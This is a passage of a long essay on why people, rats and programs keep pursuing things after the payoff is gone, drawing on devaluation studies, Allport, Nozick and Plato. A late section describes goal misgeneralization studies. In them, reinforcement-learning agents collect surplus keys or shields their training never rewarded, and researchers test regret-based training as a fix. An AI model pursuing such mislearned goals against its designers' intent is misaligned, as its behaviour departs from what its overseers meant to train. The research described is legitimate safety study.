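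A rat may also keep pressing because it has not discovered that it dislikes the food. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for a sugar solution and then made them ill once. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again before the test. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats could adjust without another taste.

To explain the disagreement, Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After one bout of illness, the rats performed the second action less but the first as much as before. Once they had tasted the sugar again, they performed the first action less too. A rat that has not tasted the sugar again can seem to act from habit when it just hasn't learned that the sugar has lost its value, in which case premise 2 fails rather than premise 5. Repeated rounds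 of illness, as in the 1981 experiment, reduce this problem because the rat tastes the pellets each time.

It is also unclear whether repeating an action makes it a habit. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes rats that learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry. After moderate training, letting them taste the pellets when they were not hungry reduced their later pressing, but after long training it did not. A second study attributed this difference to how many pellets the rats had eaten while hungry rather than how much they had pressed.

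### Stored and computed values

Reinforcement learning suggests why a rat might press a lever for food it dislikes. An agent can work out what an action is worth in two ways.

A rat can compute the value of pressing a lever when it needs to, from what the press leads to and what that result is worth now. If a press always delivers a pellet, and a pellet is worth 10, pressing is worth 1 × 10 = 10. Once illness has made the pellet worth 0, pressing is worth 1 × 0 = 0, even before the rat touches the lever again.

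Alternatively, the agent can store a number for the action and adjust it after each attempt:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward received − old value).

The 0.1 is the learning rate, which sets how much one experience changes the stored value. Illness away from the lever does not enter this formula, so the stored value of pressing stays at 10. The first unrewarded press lowers it to 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10) = 9, and after n unrewarded presses it is 10 × 0.9ⁿ.

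| Unrewarded presses since the illness | Stored value of pressing | Computed value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 0 |
| 22 | 1.0 | 0 |

The formula also shows why delivering the food would spoil the test. If each press brought a pellet worth −10, the stored value would drop below zero by the seventh press, and the rat would soon behave like one that computes. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* (2026) ran one version of the test on simulated rats with all learning switched off, which is impossible with live rats, so relearning could not affect the result.

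When the treasure-seeker loses interest in the chest, the key becomes worthless at once only if the seeker computes the key's value afresh. A seeker that has stored the value will still cross the room for the key, exactly as the key collector does, so a short removal test cannot distinguish that seeker from the collector.

A longer test might distinguish a habit from terminal value. The key keeps rewarding the collector, but the seeker gets nothing, and the seeker's stored value falls to 4.8 after seven trips. Persistence that fades with repeated disappointment therefore suggests a habit rather than terminal value.

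Persistence that doesn't fade is harder to interpret, because some habits may not depend on a stored value. In a model by Kevin Miller and colleagues, the habit system favours whatever the agent has done most often in a given situation, whether or not it was rewarded. The absence of a reward would not by itself weaken such a habit, and each repetition would strengthen it.

Balleine and Dezfouli explain habits differently, as sequences of actions that have become a single unit. The rat learns to approach the lever, press it and go to the food tray as one routine, in which each movement prompts the next. According to a peer review published with *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, they expect a habit to be fast, run the same way each time, come as a chunk and resist devaluation. If making dinner is such a routine for Alice, she may decide only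 to make dinner, and may have chopped the vegetables before she thinks of the blight.

On this account, the payoff can still affect whether the agent begins the routine, but not what it does halfway through. A value stored for the whole routine would explain why a rat that dislikes pellets still begins, so the two accounts are compatible.

### Looking for habits in people

For years, only one experiment had shown that extra training could turn people's actions into habits. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 people press keys for M&Ms or corn chips in a brain scanner. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and returned to the keys, which now delivered nothing. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they were sick of, but the three-day group kept pressing.

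*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce a similar effect, made between 2011 and 2016. The last two closely copied Tricomi's procedure, but without the scanner.

| What people worked for | How the experimenters devalued it | Amounts of training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock (74 people) | Disconnected the electrodes on one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
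| Avoiding a loud noise (72 people) | Removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Coins in a game (43 people) | Announced that some coins now reduced the score | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
| Snacks, in New York (64 people) | Let people eat their fill of one snack | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| Snacks, in Amsterdam (51 people) | Let people eat their fill of one snack | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

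More training did not reliably make people more persistent in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, a signal on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which people could prevent by pressing a left pedal. The right side worked the same way. After training, the experimenters disconnected one wrist and told people it was safe. Presses to protect that wrist fell by 74%, while presses to protect the wrist that was still connected fell by 2%.

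Some people kept protecting a wrist that could no longer be shocked. De Wit and colleagues asked everyone afterwards to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they had believed that the signal no longer meant a shock. The average was 86 after brief training and 83 after long training, so people mostly believed it but not completely.

That small doubt could explain many of the leftover presses. If avoiding a shock matters ten times as much as the effort of pressing a pedal, then by the c/V rule any credence above 10% justifies pressing. A rating of 85 is not exactly a credence of 15% in a shock, and the averages don't show whether the doubters were the ones who pressed. But pressing "just in case" would have been sensible for anyone with that much doubt, and it would have looked like a habit.

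People can also feel that they are acting automatically and still respond to the outcomes of their actions. In the Amsterdam experiment, the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". Yet when the experimenters told everyone to work only for the snack they preferred, with less than a second to respond, they pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than three times for the other.

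De Wit and colleagues mention two studies that cast doubt on stored values as a model of human habits. People who relied more on computed values adjusted better to devaluation, as expected, but how much they relied on stored values made no difference, so devaluation tests may mainly measure how well people plan.

Pool and colleagues (2022) repeated the snack experiment in several laboratories and again found no effect of training in their planned analysis. In an unplanned analysis, they found that most people in both groups had failed to adjust after the devaluation, and suggested that a single day may be enough to form a habit. Gera and colleagues (2023), who again used a scanner, found much the same.

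*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many of these people more likely still wanted the snack, since they did not have to eat it straight away and might enjoy it later. The paper describes a study in which smokers who had just smoked kept working for cigarettes, knowing they would soon want more. Those smokers expected the payoff to return, so premise 3 failed, and their persistence was instrumental by aim.

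Money avoids this problem because people don't get full of it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had 107 students press keys for pictures of gold bars and diamonds, which added to their pay. They then told the students that one of the two would now reduce their pay. Training for three days instead of one did not make the students more persistent and, if anything, made them less so. In the analysis, 40 of the 52 students who trained for three days fell in the group that adjusted most to the change, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for one.

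Students who still rated the devalued reward as pleasant tended to change their pressing less. The correlation between the success of the devaluation and the change in pressing was 0.32. When the researchers reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's studies, they found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits.

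Habits show up more clearly when people have to hurry. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people which of four keys to press for each of four symbols, some in one session and others over four days, and then changed the correct key for two of the symbols. When people had to respond almost at once, those with four days of practice were more likely to press the old key. With a little more time, the difference between the groups vanished. After four days of practice, the old response was evidently ready before people could think, but thinking was enough to stop it.

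Time pressure does not reveal habits in every test, though. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) found that its effects differed between tasks in which people had to relearn responses, as in Hardwick's study, and tasks in which the experimenters devalued a reward. The tasks had only two possible responses, which makes a slip hard to tell from a random error. Removing the link between response and reward has not worked better than devaluation. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that a test in which responding prevents the reward did not detect habits either.

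These failures do not show that people rarely act from habit. A diary study cited by de Wit and colleagues found that everyday habits took an average of 66 days to form, while laboratory training seldom lasts more than a few days. But the experiments make habit a weaker explanation when someone who has time to think persists in a pursuit they took up last week, at a noticeable sacrifice.

### Do habits have goals of their own?

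A professor walks up to the door he has used for years, although he knows builders have closed it. Most habit researchers would say the familiar path triggered the walk. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue that habitual behaviour always serves some goal. They say it does respond to changes in its payoff, but more slowly, because people pay less attention to the consequences of a routine. When a habit long outlasts its original goal, they think it has probably become attached to another.

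De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) argue in *Kicking the habit* that a devaluation test shows a habit only if it is sensitive enough and devalues the outcome that controls the behaviour. In their example, people play a game in which they press keys to produce pictures of fruit, some of which earn points. Devaluing a fruit can leave people's responses unchanged, which researchers had taken as a sign of habit. But people did respond to changes in the value of the points, so they had apparently been working for points. Frank would have made the same mistake if he had tested Suzie's interest in him by taking away something other than the concert.

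De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, applies this to the cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn. People who always have popcorn at the cinema may feel that the film is incomplete without it, so they could be eating for the experience, however bad the popcorn tastes.

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, object that the claim that all behaviour serves a goal cannot be refuted. However many goals a researcher shows a habit doesn't depend on, somebody could still propose another. They add that if people with a strong popcorn habit valued the stale popcorn, one would expect them to say they liked it, and they did not.

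The objection works against Kruglanski and Szumowska's general claim, but not against De Houwer's particular one. Completing the cinema experience is a specific goal that researchers can test for, and someone can want popcorn for that reason without liking its taste. De Houwer says that if further studies don't support this explanation, we should accept that the behaviour is a habit.

Habit can also be used to explain either result. Persistence after devaluation counts as habit, and people who stop may have noticed the habit and overridden it. Wood and colleagues explain the disappointing laboratory results this way, but they also propose checking response times, since overriding a habit should slow people down even when they respond correctly.

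They looked for this delay in data from De Houwer's own experiments, in which the rules for earning points had changed. People were slower on the items designed to produce habits than on the others, and the gap closed over 36 trials. But people might have been slower on those items because they were more confusing, and everybody had practised all the items a great deal. In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) replied that the reanalysis was misleading and that a finer-grained one supports an explanation based on goals. They also argued that Wood and colleagues had dismissed such explanations too easily.

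To decide a particular case, researchers would have to name the rival goal in advance, then change the goal and the surroundings separately.

| Change | If the conduct is a habit | If it serves the named goal |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the goal in another way, in the same surroundings | It continues | It stops |
| Change a detail of the surroundings that has no bearing on the goal | It weakens | It continues |

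A follow-up to the popcorn study shows how hard it is to make these changes separately. When people watched music videos in a darkened meeting room, even those with strong popcorn habits ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Wood and colleagues take this as evidence that the cinema had triggered the habit. But the meeting room also offered no cinema experience to complete, so De Houwer's explanation predicts the same result.

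A better test is to keep people in the cinema but disrupt the way they eat. In 2011, Neal, Wood and colleagues had people eat with their non-dominant hand, and the habitual eaters then ate less when the popcorn was stale. A film with popcorn is presumably just as complete whichever hand people use, so this result favours the habit explanation.

Lin and colleagues (2016) varied a detail even less connected to anyone's goals, an abstract image on a screen. Hungry people learned to choose carrots whenever the image appeared. Later they could choose M&Ms instead. Those with long training chose carrots more often when the image was on the screen than when it was not, and it is hard to think of a goal that the image would serve. This shows that surroundings can trigger a choice, but not that every habit works this way.

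### What a habit is evidence of

If Alice eats vegetables out of habit, we can't tell from her dinners whether she wants vegetables for themselves, or for health, thrift or any other end. She may have such ends, and may even love vegetables, but she would eat them tonight anyway. Adams's rats likewise pressed a lever out of habit, for pellets they had learned to avoid.

A habit can also serve an end that the person is not pursuing at the time. Wood and colleagues give the example of fastening a seat belt. The habit keeps people safe, but they need not think about safety, even unconsciously, each time they reach for the belt. An observer who sees how well a habit serves someone's interests can easily mistake it for purposeful action.

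Alice's assistant could ask her on Monday morning, away from the kitchen, to choose her dinner for Thursday. It could also serve dinner somewhere unfamiliar. If she still chooses vegetables when she has time to think and nothing around her prompts the usual choice, habit doesn't explain her choice. If she chooses ice cream on Monday but vegetables when Thursday comes, she is probably choosing the vegetables out of habit.

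A habit that has lost its payoff may still belong to a policy worth having. Suppose Alice loses 0.1 units of utility by stopping to think about dinner, and 2 units by eating vegetables that have no payoff. Acting from habit is then better than deliberating every night if vegetables have a payoff on more than 19 evenings in 20. If a blight permanently removes the payoff, the habit becomes a bad one, but she could have been sure of noticing only by deliberating every night.

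Habits can also keep people going when their motivation lapses. For two weeks, Rebar and colleagues (2014) tracked people's intentions to exercise and measured their activity with motion sensors. People with stronger habits were more active on days when their intentions were weak, but habit strength made no difference on days when they firmly intended to exercise.

Ignoring a missing payoff sometimes even earns more than responding to it. In an experiment by Schwabe and Wolf (2011), people chose repeatedly between two responses, and the rewards stopped during some parts of the session. Participants whom the experimenters had stressed kept making their usual choice, while the others began trying alternatives. The stressed participants earned more overall because the rewards came back before the others had returned to their usual choice.

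## When a means becomes an end

A pursuit can also outlast its payoff because the person has come to want it for itself. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives generally grow out of earlier ones, such as hunger or fear of disgrace, and then stop depending on them. He compared this to a tree, which continues the life of its seed but no longer needs the seed to feed it.

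Allport called this functional autonomy. He was arguing against psychoanalysts, who traced adult interests to sexual drives, and against the psychologist William McDougall, who traced them to a short list of inborn instincts. In McDougall's theory, the parental instinct drives a collector of bric-a-brac, a kindly philanthropist and a mother alike. Allport replied that people are driven by motives that exist now, and that an adult motive's tie to its origin is only historical.

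A motive can be functionally autonomous without being a new end. According to Tarabay and Teunisse (2020), Allport's 1961 definition requires only that the tensions behind an acquired motive differ in kind from the tensions it grew out of. A compulsion could meet that condition as easily as a love of music. Allport later separated "perseverative" autonomy, as in addictions and routines, from "propriate" autonomy, which covers the interests and values central to a person's sense of self. His 1937 evidence mixes the two, so each case could involve a new end, a habit or a remaining payoff.

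### The sailor, the workman and the rats

Allport begins with an ex-sailor who craves the sea. The man may have gone to sea to earn a living, but now he is a wealthy banker and his craving has grown. Habit is a poor explanation, since little in a bank resembles his old workplace. Other payoffs are harder to rule out. If he misses his shipmates, the sea is still a means, and a reunion ashore might satisfy him. He also gives up nothing by longing, so his craving would be better evidence that the sea has become an end if he left the bank for a month to sail.

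Allport's workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, although his security and other people's praise no longer depend on his standards, and careful work may cost him money. Some of this may be habit, if he measures everything twice without thinking. An observer could test this by giving him an unfamiliar material, for which he has no routine. If he took the trouble to learn to work it well, habit would not explain that.

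Self-respect might be a remaining payoff for the craftsman, as it was for the people who kept solving puzzles to prove their ability. But he would have little reason to be ashamed of a bad job if he didn't care about good work, so his shame may be a sign that good work has become an end for him. He may instead care only about being a good craftsman himself, so it would help to know whether other people's shoddy work bothers him too.

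Allport cited an experiment by W. C. Olson, who put collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, on the ears of rats. The rats tried to clean it off. Olson applied it again four days later, and from then on they cleaned their ears significantly more than untreated rats did. A month after the experiment began, he could find no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal. Allport acknowledged that the experiment does not show whether the behaviour was permanent.

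Habit is the natural explanation, because the rats had practised for weeks and nothing suggests that they had come to want clean ears. They may even still have been relieving an itch, since skin can itch without looking irritated.

Allport's most convincing example of a new end is a mother who did not want her child. At first she looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, and perhaps hopes that he will support her in old age. Allport then removes these payoffs. The grown son is a criminal who drains her savings, the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, the law no longer obliges her to help, and she takes no pride in him. She stands by him anyway. Helping an adult in constant trouble keeps requiring new decisions, so habit can explain little of her behaviour. Guilt might explain more, but nobody can test for it because Allport describes a familiar type of mother rather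 than a woman anyone studied.

The table sorts some of his other evidence.

| Who persisted | What they did | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | Kept up a faster pace after a special incentive ended | A remaining payoff, since managers now knew how fast they could work, or habit |
| Rats that had learned an act while hungry | Often performed it when full | Habit |
| Rats that had learned a long path to a goal | Used it for a time after learning a shorter one | Habit |
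| Molluscs that burrow with the tide | Kept the rhythm for several days in a laboratory | A bodily rhythm |
| People interrupted in a trivial task | Returned to it despite opposition | A new end, finishing the task, which lapses once they finish |
| People with a phobia that began with one accident | Went on fearing the same thing for life | A remaining payoff, since avoiding what they fear brings relief |
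| Students who took a course because they had to | Became absorbed in the subject, perhaps for life | A new end, if no career depends on it |

### Skills that stop driving anyone

Allport had adapted his idea from the psychologist Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 that "mechanisms", the steps by which people satisfy a need, can turn into "drives". McDougall objected that if this were true, a habit should drive people harder the more they practised it. People practise few skills more than walking, speaking and dressing, yet they nearly always do these things for some further reason.

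Allport accepted this as a criticism of Woodworth's wording and amended the theory. He now held that a skill drives people only while they are still acquiring it. Small children walk for the sake of walking, and learner drivers are eager to master the car, but both skills become mere means once they are automatic. Science, art and religion can hold a person's interest for life because nobody ever completes them.

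The amendment fits the workman, whose skill is never perfect, but it weakens some of Allport's other evidence. A rat has nothing left to master in cleaning its ears, so the amended theory doesn't explain why it continues, and habit becomes the better explanation. Allport also concedes in a footnote that some people seem to enjoy walking or talking for its own sake, though they mastered both in early childhood, so incomplete mastery can't be the only thing that sustains a new end.

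A pursuit that persists after its payoff is removed may still be a means. If a cabinetmaker keeps working only because his skill is imperfect, he may want mastery rather than cabinets. He would then lose interest if he achieved it, while someone who loved making cabinets would carry on.

The philosopher Peter Bertocci, whose position was closer to McDougall's, criticised the theory in 1940. He doubted that Allport had explained what keeps a motive going once it has lost its connection with more basic urges. If some lasting urge, such as a need for self-respect, sustains the workman's standards, those standards may still be instrumental by aim. But a critic who makes this objection should name the urge and say what would happen if it were satisfied in another way. Otherwise the objection is as hard to refute as the claim that every habit serves some goal.

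In 1942 the psychologist David McClelland proposed a simpler account in *Functional Autonomy of Motives as an Extinction Phenomenon*: a motive that seems independent may be dying out too slowly for anyone to notice. This is plausible when the old payoffs were irregular, as they usually are outside the laboratory. A craftsman whose careful work only occasionally won him a new customer might take as long to notice that the payoff had stopped as the writer who sold one story in 20.

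Extinction also requires repeating the behavior without reward. The banker no longer goes to sea, so his craving could survive for decades without having become independent of its original reward. McClelland's account implies that the craving should fade if he sails regularly without being paid, whereas sailing should sustain it if he has come to love the sea for itself.

### Three histories of the same love

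Suppose the banker does sail, at some expense, and an observer manages to rule out habit and every other payoff. The banker then wants to be at sea for its own sake, but he could have come to want this in at least three ways.

| When he came to love the sea | What the sea was to him while he worked |
|---|---|
| On his first voyage | Both a living and an end |
| During his years as a sailor | At first only a living, later an end as well |
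| After he became a banker | Only a living |

All three men sail today, so watching them now can't show which history is true. Someone would have had to offer the young sailor equal pay ashore and see whether he took it. Even that would show only what he wanted at the time, since he might have accepted the offer at 20 and refused it at 30.

In the last history, the removal itself may have created the end, as it might have for Alice. A man who never thought about the sea while it was his job may idealise it once he has a desk job. This fits Allport's claim that the craving can grow as the sailor's need to earn a living recedes into the past.

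Even if he first went to sea only for wages, the sea is no less an end for him now. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein accepts that people's attachment to reality became an end in the same way, but argues that this history still matters when we ask what is good for them.

### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, feeling as if they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel.

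Nozick's machine is in effect a removal test. It provides all the happiness that real friendships and achievements might bring, so people no longer need them as a means to happiness. If people wanted contact with reality only for happiness, they should plug in.

Most people say they would not plug into the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants refused in a study by Dan Weijers (2014), and 71% refused a shorter version of the story tested by Hindriks and Douven (2018). But Weijers found that about a third of those who refused had not accepted the story's assumptions. Some worried, for instance, that the machine would break down. Because they doubted that it would supply the happiness, their refusal is weak evidence of whether they want anything else.

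People might also refuse out of moral duty, since a person in a tank can't help anybody. Nozick's 1989 version addresses this by letting everyone else use a machine too. He also dismissed the distress people might feel before plugging in, arguing that a lifetime of happiness would outweigh a few bad moments. According to the encyclopedia, however, people often refuse short-term distress even when it would benefit them, as when they avoid the dentist.

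Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, accepts that people care about reality for itself. He is defending hedonism about well-being, the view that only happiness is good for a person in itself, and he argues that people's refusal to plug in is poor evidence against it:

1. When something regularly brings people happiness, they come to want it, and eventually they want it for itself.
2. Deception almost always ends in suffering, so people come to want contact with reality for itself.
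3. The machine is a rare case in which losing contact with reality would make people happier.
4. People refuse it because they formed the desire in ordinary life, where it served them well.

Silverstein says he might begin studying philosophy because it makes him happy and come to want it so much that he would continue even if it no longer did. He also cites the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who pursue only their own happiness tend not to find it. The same learning that attaches people to philosophy, friendship and reality should therefore discourage them from aiming directly at happiness, as they would by plugging into the experience machine.

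The encyclopedia's objection is that this argument assumes people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure, while most people's refusal to plug in seems to show the opposite. The objection would be strong if Silverstein thought people refused the machine in order to be happy, but he thinks past happiness produced a desire for something else. In the terms used earlier, that desire is instrumental by origin but terminal by aim, and his account predicts the refusal.

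Silverstein's account is a claim about psychology, and people might have become attached to reality in other ways. He says the account doesn't require happiness to be the only source of desire, as long as it is a major one. He also admits in a note that if philosophy kept making him unhappy, he would eventually stop wanting it. A terminal desire can therefore fade when its old payoff disappears, much as a habit does. So even if McClelland showed that the workman's standards were slowly declining, that would not show that the workman never cared about good work for its own sake.

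Silverstein goes further and argues that because all desires can be traced to happiness, they point to happiness as the only thing good in itself. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, replies that this would not follow even if the psychology were right. If people hold their values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce, that would not make reproduction the only good, or make people's belief that it is good more reliable than their other beliefs about value. Lin's reply seems right. The cause of a desire can give us reason to doubt that the desired thing is good in itself, but it does not by itself show that the cause is what really matters.

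Lin also prefers a different question from Nozick's. He asks whether two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one in a machine and one in reality, are equally good for the people living them. Nobody has to choose whether to plug in, so fear of a breakdown is no longer a reason to prefer reality. Silverstein could still say that ordinary life has trained us to judge the real life better, but he would then have to explain why that training affects a comparison in which the real life is no less happy.

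### Would people leave the machine?

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard doubted that most refusals to enter Nozick's experience machine had much to do with reality. Entering would mean giving up the life one already has, and people often prefer to keep what they have, whatever it is, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. In experiments published in 2010, De Brigard reversed the question by asking participants to imagine learning that they were already living in an experience machine and to decide whether to return to reality. The results are reported in The Chronicle of Higher Education.

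| What participants learned about their real life | Share who chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people refuse the machine because they value reality, most should also want to leave it once inside. Only about half wanted to, and the prospect of being rich in Monaco after leaving did not increase the number.

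A rough calculation shows how much the status quo might matter. Suppose each person would always choose reality, always choose the machine, or always keep the life they have. People who choose reality and people who keep their present life will both refuse to enter the machine, but only those who choose reality will leave it. If 84% refuse to enter and 54% leave, then 30% would keep the life they have. Using 71% instead of 84%, it would be 17%. These figures come from different people answering different questions, so the calculation is only an illustration, but in both cases more people choose reality than keep the status quo.

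Preferring one's present life need not be a bias either. Participants who left De Brigard's imaginary machine would lose everyone they thought they knew. Wanting to keep one's family is a reason to stay that has little to do with whether the family is real. Similarly, someone who refuses to enter may be thinking of the real family she would leave behind. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

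These results challenge Silverstein's explanation as well as Nozick's. Silverstein explains why people are attached to reality, but if many of them are mainly attached to their present lives, he has less to explain. The choice of the 13% who preferred prison is hard to explain by attachment to the status quo. They may value reality highly as an end, unless they were curious or did not take the prison seriously.

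### Two programs that kept collecting

Nobody recorded how Allport's sailor came to love the sea, but a trained program's history can be known exactly because its designers decide what earns a reward. In 2022, two groups of researchers described programs that kept gathering objects after the objects had stopped being useful.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to move through mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it reached. Each key opened one chest, and only opening a chest earned a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

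The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward, though half of the keys couldn't open anything. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it had already collected.

The agent in a game from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. The agent could also pick up shields. A monster that ran into a shielded agent was destroyed along with the shield. The best strategy was to concentrate on shields while there were monsters, then on apples.

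The researchers trained one agent in games of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it in games of 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left it with fewer apples. Agents trained in games of 100 or 200 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and once the monsters had gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. The agent trained in short games adjusted partly, collecting more apples after the monsters had gone, but fewer than the others did.

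In both cases the pursuit certainly began as a means, because the designers know that nothing in the game ever rewarded collecting keys or shields. An observer who saw only the tests might have concluded that the designers had rewarded keys and shields all along.

Both groups found that more varied training could prevent such mistakes. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

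*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines what to do when the informative levels are rare. Ordinary training aims for a high average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only one level in 1,000 has surplus keys. An agent that collects too many keys but otherwise plays perfectly loses at most 0.001 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may well produce such an agent.

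Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. A second program looks for the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent scores 0.4 below the best possible on some level because it collects surplus keys, that level will keep coming up until the agent improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its average score on any new mixture of the same levels will be within that margin of the best possible average.

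Their experiments included a version of the keys and chests game in which most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rare ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. Ordinary training produced over-collecting until about 10% of the levels had surplus keys. The most flexible regret-based method avoided it even when only one level in 100,000 had surplus keys, provided the researchers supplied the best possible score for each level. When the method had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training. The agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

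### An end or a leftover policy?

Langosco and colleagues describe their agent as having learned the objective of collecting keys, and that description predicts its behaviour well. The agent competently found its way to keys wherever they were, and it could not have been repeating a memorised route because each maze was new.

The paper also proposes a measure of goal-directedness, which compares how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed set of responses. In a simple grid, an agent that reliably went to where its goal used to be had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed, while an agent that had memorised one route and then got lost had a probability of about 7%. The key collector was not tested this way, but it behaved much more like the first agent.

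An agent's path can reveal a goal in this sense without showing that the agent values anything for its own sake. Shah and colleagues state that their definition of a goal requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to pursue it. A set of learned responses that steers an agent towards keys in any maze would meet this definition.

The idea of an end is harder to apply to the coin-seeking agent when its two parts are considered separately. An actor chose the agent's moves, and a critic estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic gave its highest estimates at the end wall, with or without a coin there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place the critic rated highest. If the agent had an end, the actor's moves and the critic's estimates suggest different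 answers about what it was.

Even if the critic gave a surplus key a high estimate, the key could still be only a means. The critic predicts reward, and keys never earned any, so a high estimate would mean that it was still predicting reward from chests. In a person, this would be a mistaken belief that the key was still useful for opening chests.

The best reason to call the key collecting a leftover policy is that it could not teach the agent anything new. The imaginary key collector received a reward of 10 for each key, so it would learn to pull a lever that produced keys. The agent in the mazes behaved like that collector but had the treasure-seeker's rewards. If it had kept learning during the test, it would not have learned to pull a lever for surplus keys, and the delay to its reward would have discouraged it from collecting them.

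Another of Shah and colleagues' agents did keep learning. It earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. As its skill improved, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave enough trees standing, as McClelland would have expected, except in versions of the game where trees could not grow back once they were all gone.

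People are different in this respect, because something they have come to love can motivate them to learn. A banker who loves the sea may study navigation at 60, and a workman who loves good work may master a new material that nobody pays him to use. The equivalent for Olson's rats would be learning to press a lever that only brushed their ears.

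## Goods wanted both for themselves and for what they bring

Allport's sailor may have loved the sea while he still needed the wages, and people want many ordinary goods in both ways.

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, Plato's brother Glaucon describes three classes of goods to Socrates, including goods wanted both for themselves and for what they bring.

| Why people want them | Glaucon's examples |
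|---|---|
| Only for themselves | Joy and harmless pleasures |
| For themselves and for their results | Understanding, sight and health |
| Only for their results | Exercise, medical treatment, practising medicine and making money |

Socrates puts justice in the middle class of goods, which he thinks is the best of the three. Glaucon replies that most people put it in the last, as a burden they bear for the sake of rewards and a good name.

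Glaucon doesn't share this opinion, but he has never heard anyone refute it to his satisfaction. He asks Socrates to leave the rewards aside and explain what justice does in the soul, and he offers two thought experiments that work as removal tests. In the first, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible. He seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Arguing on behalf of the majority, Glaucon says that a just man with such a ring would do the same, because people are just only when they have to be.

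Glaucon's second case compares a just man everybody thinks is unjust with an unjust man everybody thinks is just. Glaucon takes away the just man's good name because, as long as he has it, nobody can tell whether he is just for the sake of justice or for the honours and gifts. Aristotle later supposed only that nothing would result from virtue, whereas Glaucon's just man is whipped, racked, blinded with a branding iron and crucified.

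Another brother, Adeimantus, removes the favour of the gods, a payoff that Batson's sealed envelopes left in place. According to the poets, sacrifices can win the gods over, so an unjust man could buy their pardon with some of his profits. But Adeimantus still wants Socrates to explain what effect justice has, by its own nature, on the person who has it, whether or not gods and men notice. A person who was just only to keep her soul healthy would therefore pass his test, although she would want justice purely as a means.

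### What the test measures

Some people enjoy exercise, though Glaucon lists it among the things people want only for their results. Suppose a runner gets 3 units of value from enjoying a run and 7 from its health benefits, and the time and effort subtract 2. The enjoyment is part of what she values in running itself, so the 3 is terminal value and the 7 is instrumental.

If running stops improving her health, and she knows it, a run is still worth 3 to her. That outweighs its burden of 2, so she keeps running. If the burden had been 4, she would have run while it improved her health, when a run was worth 10, and stopped afterwards, when it was worth only 3. She enjoys running equally in both cases.

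Let T be the terminal value of a pursuit, M the value of its payoff and C its cost. The agent pursues it before the payoff is removed if T + M > C, and afterwards if T > C. So if the agent persists, T exceeds C. If it stops, the payoff mattered, but T could be anything from zero up to C.

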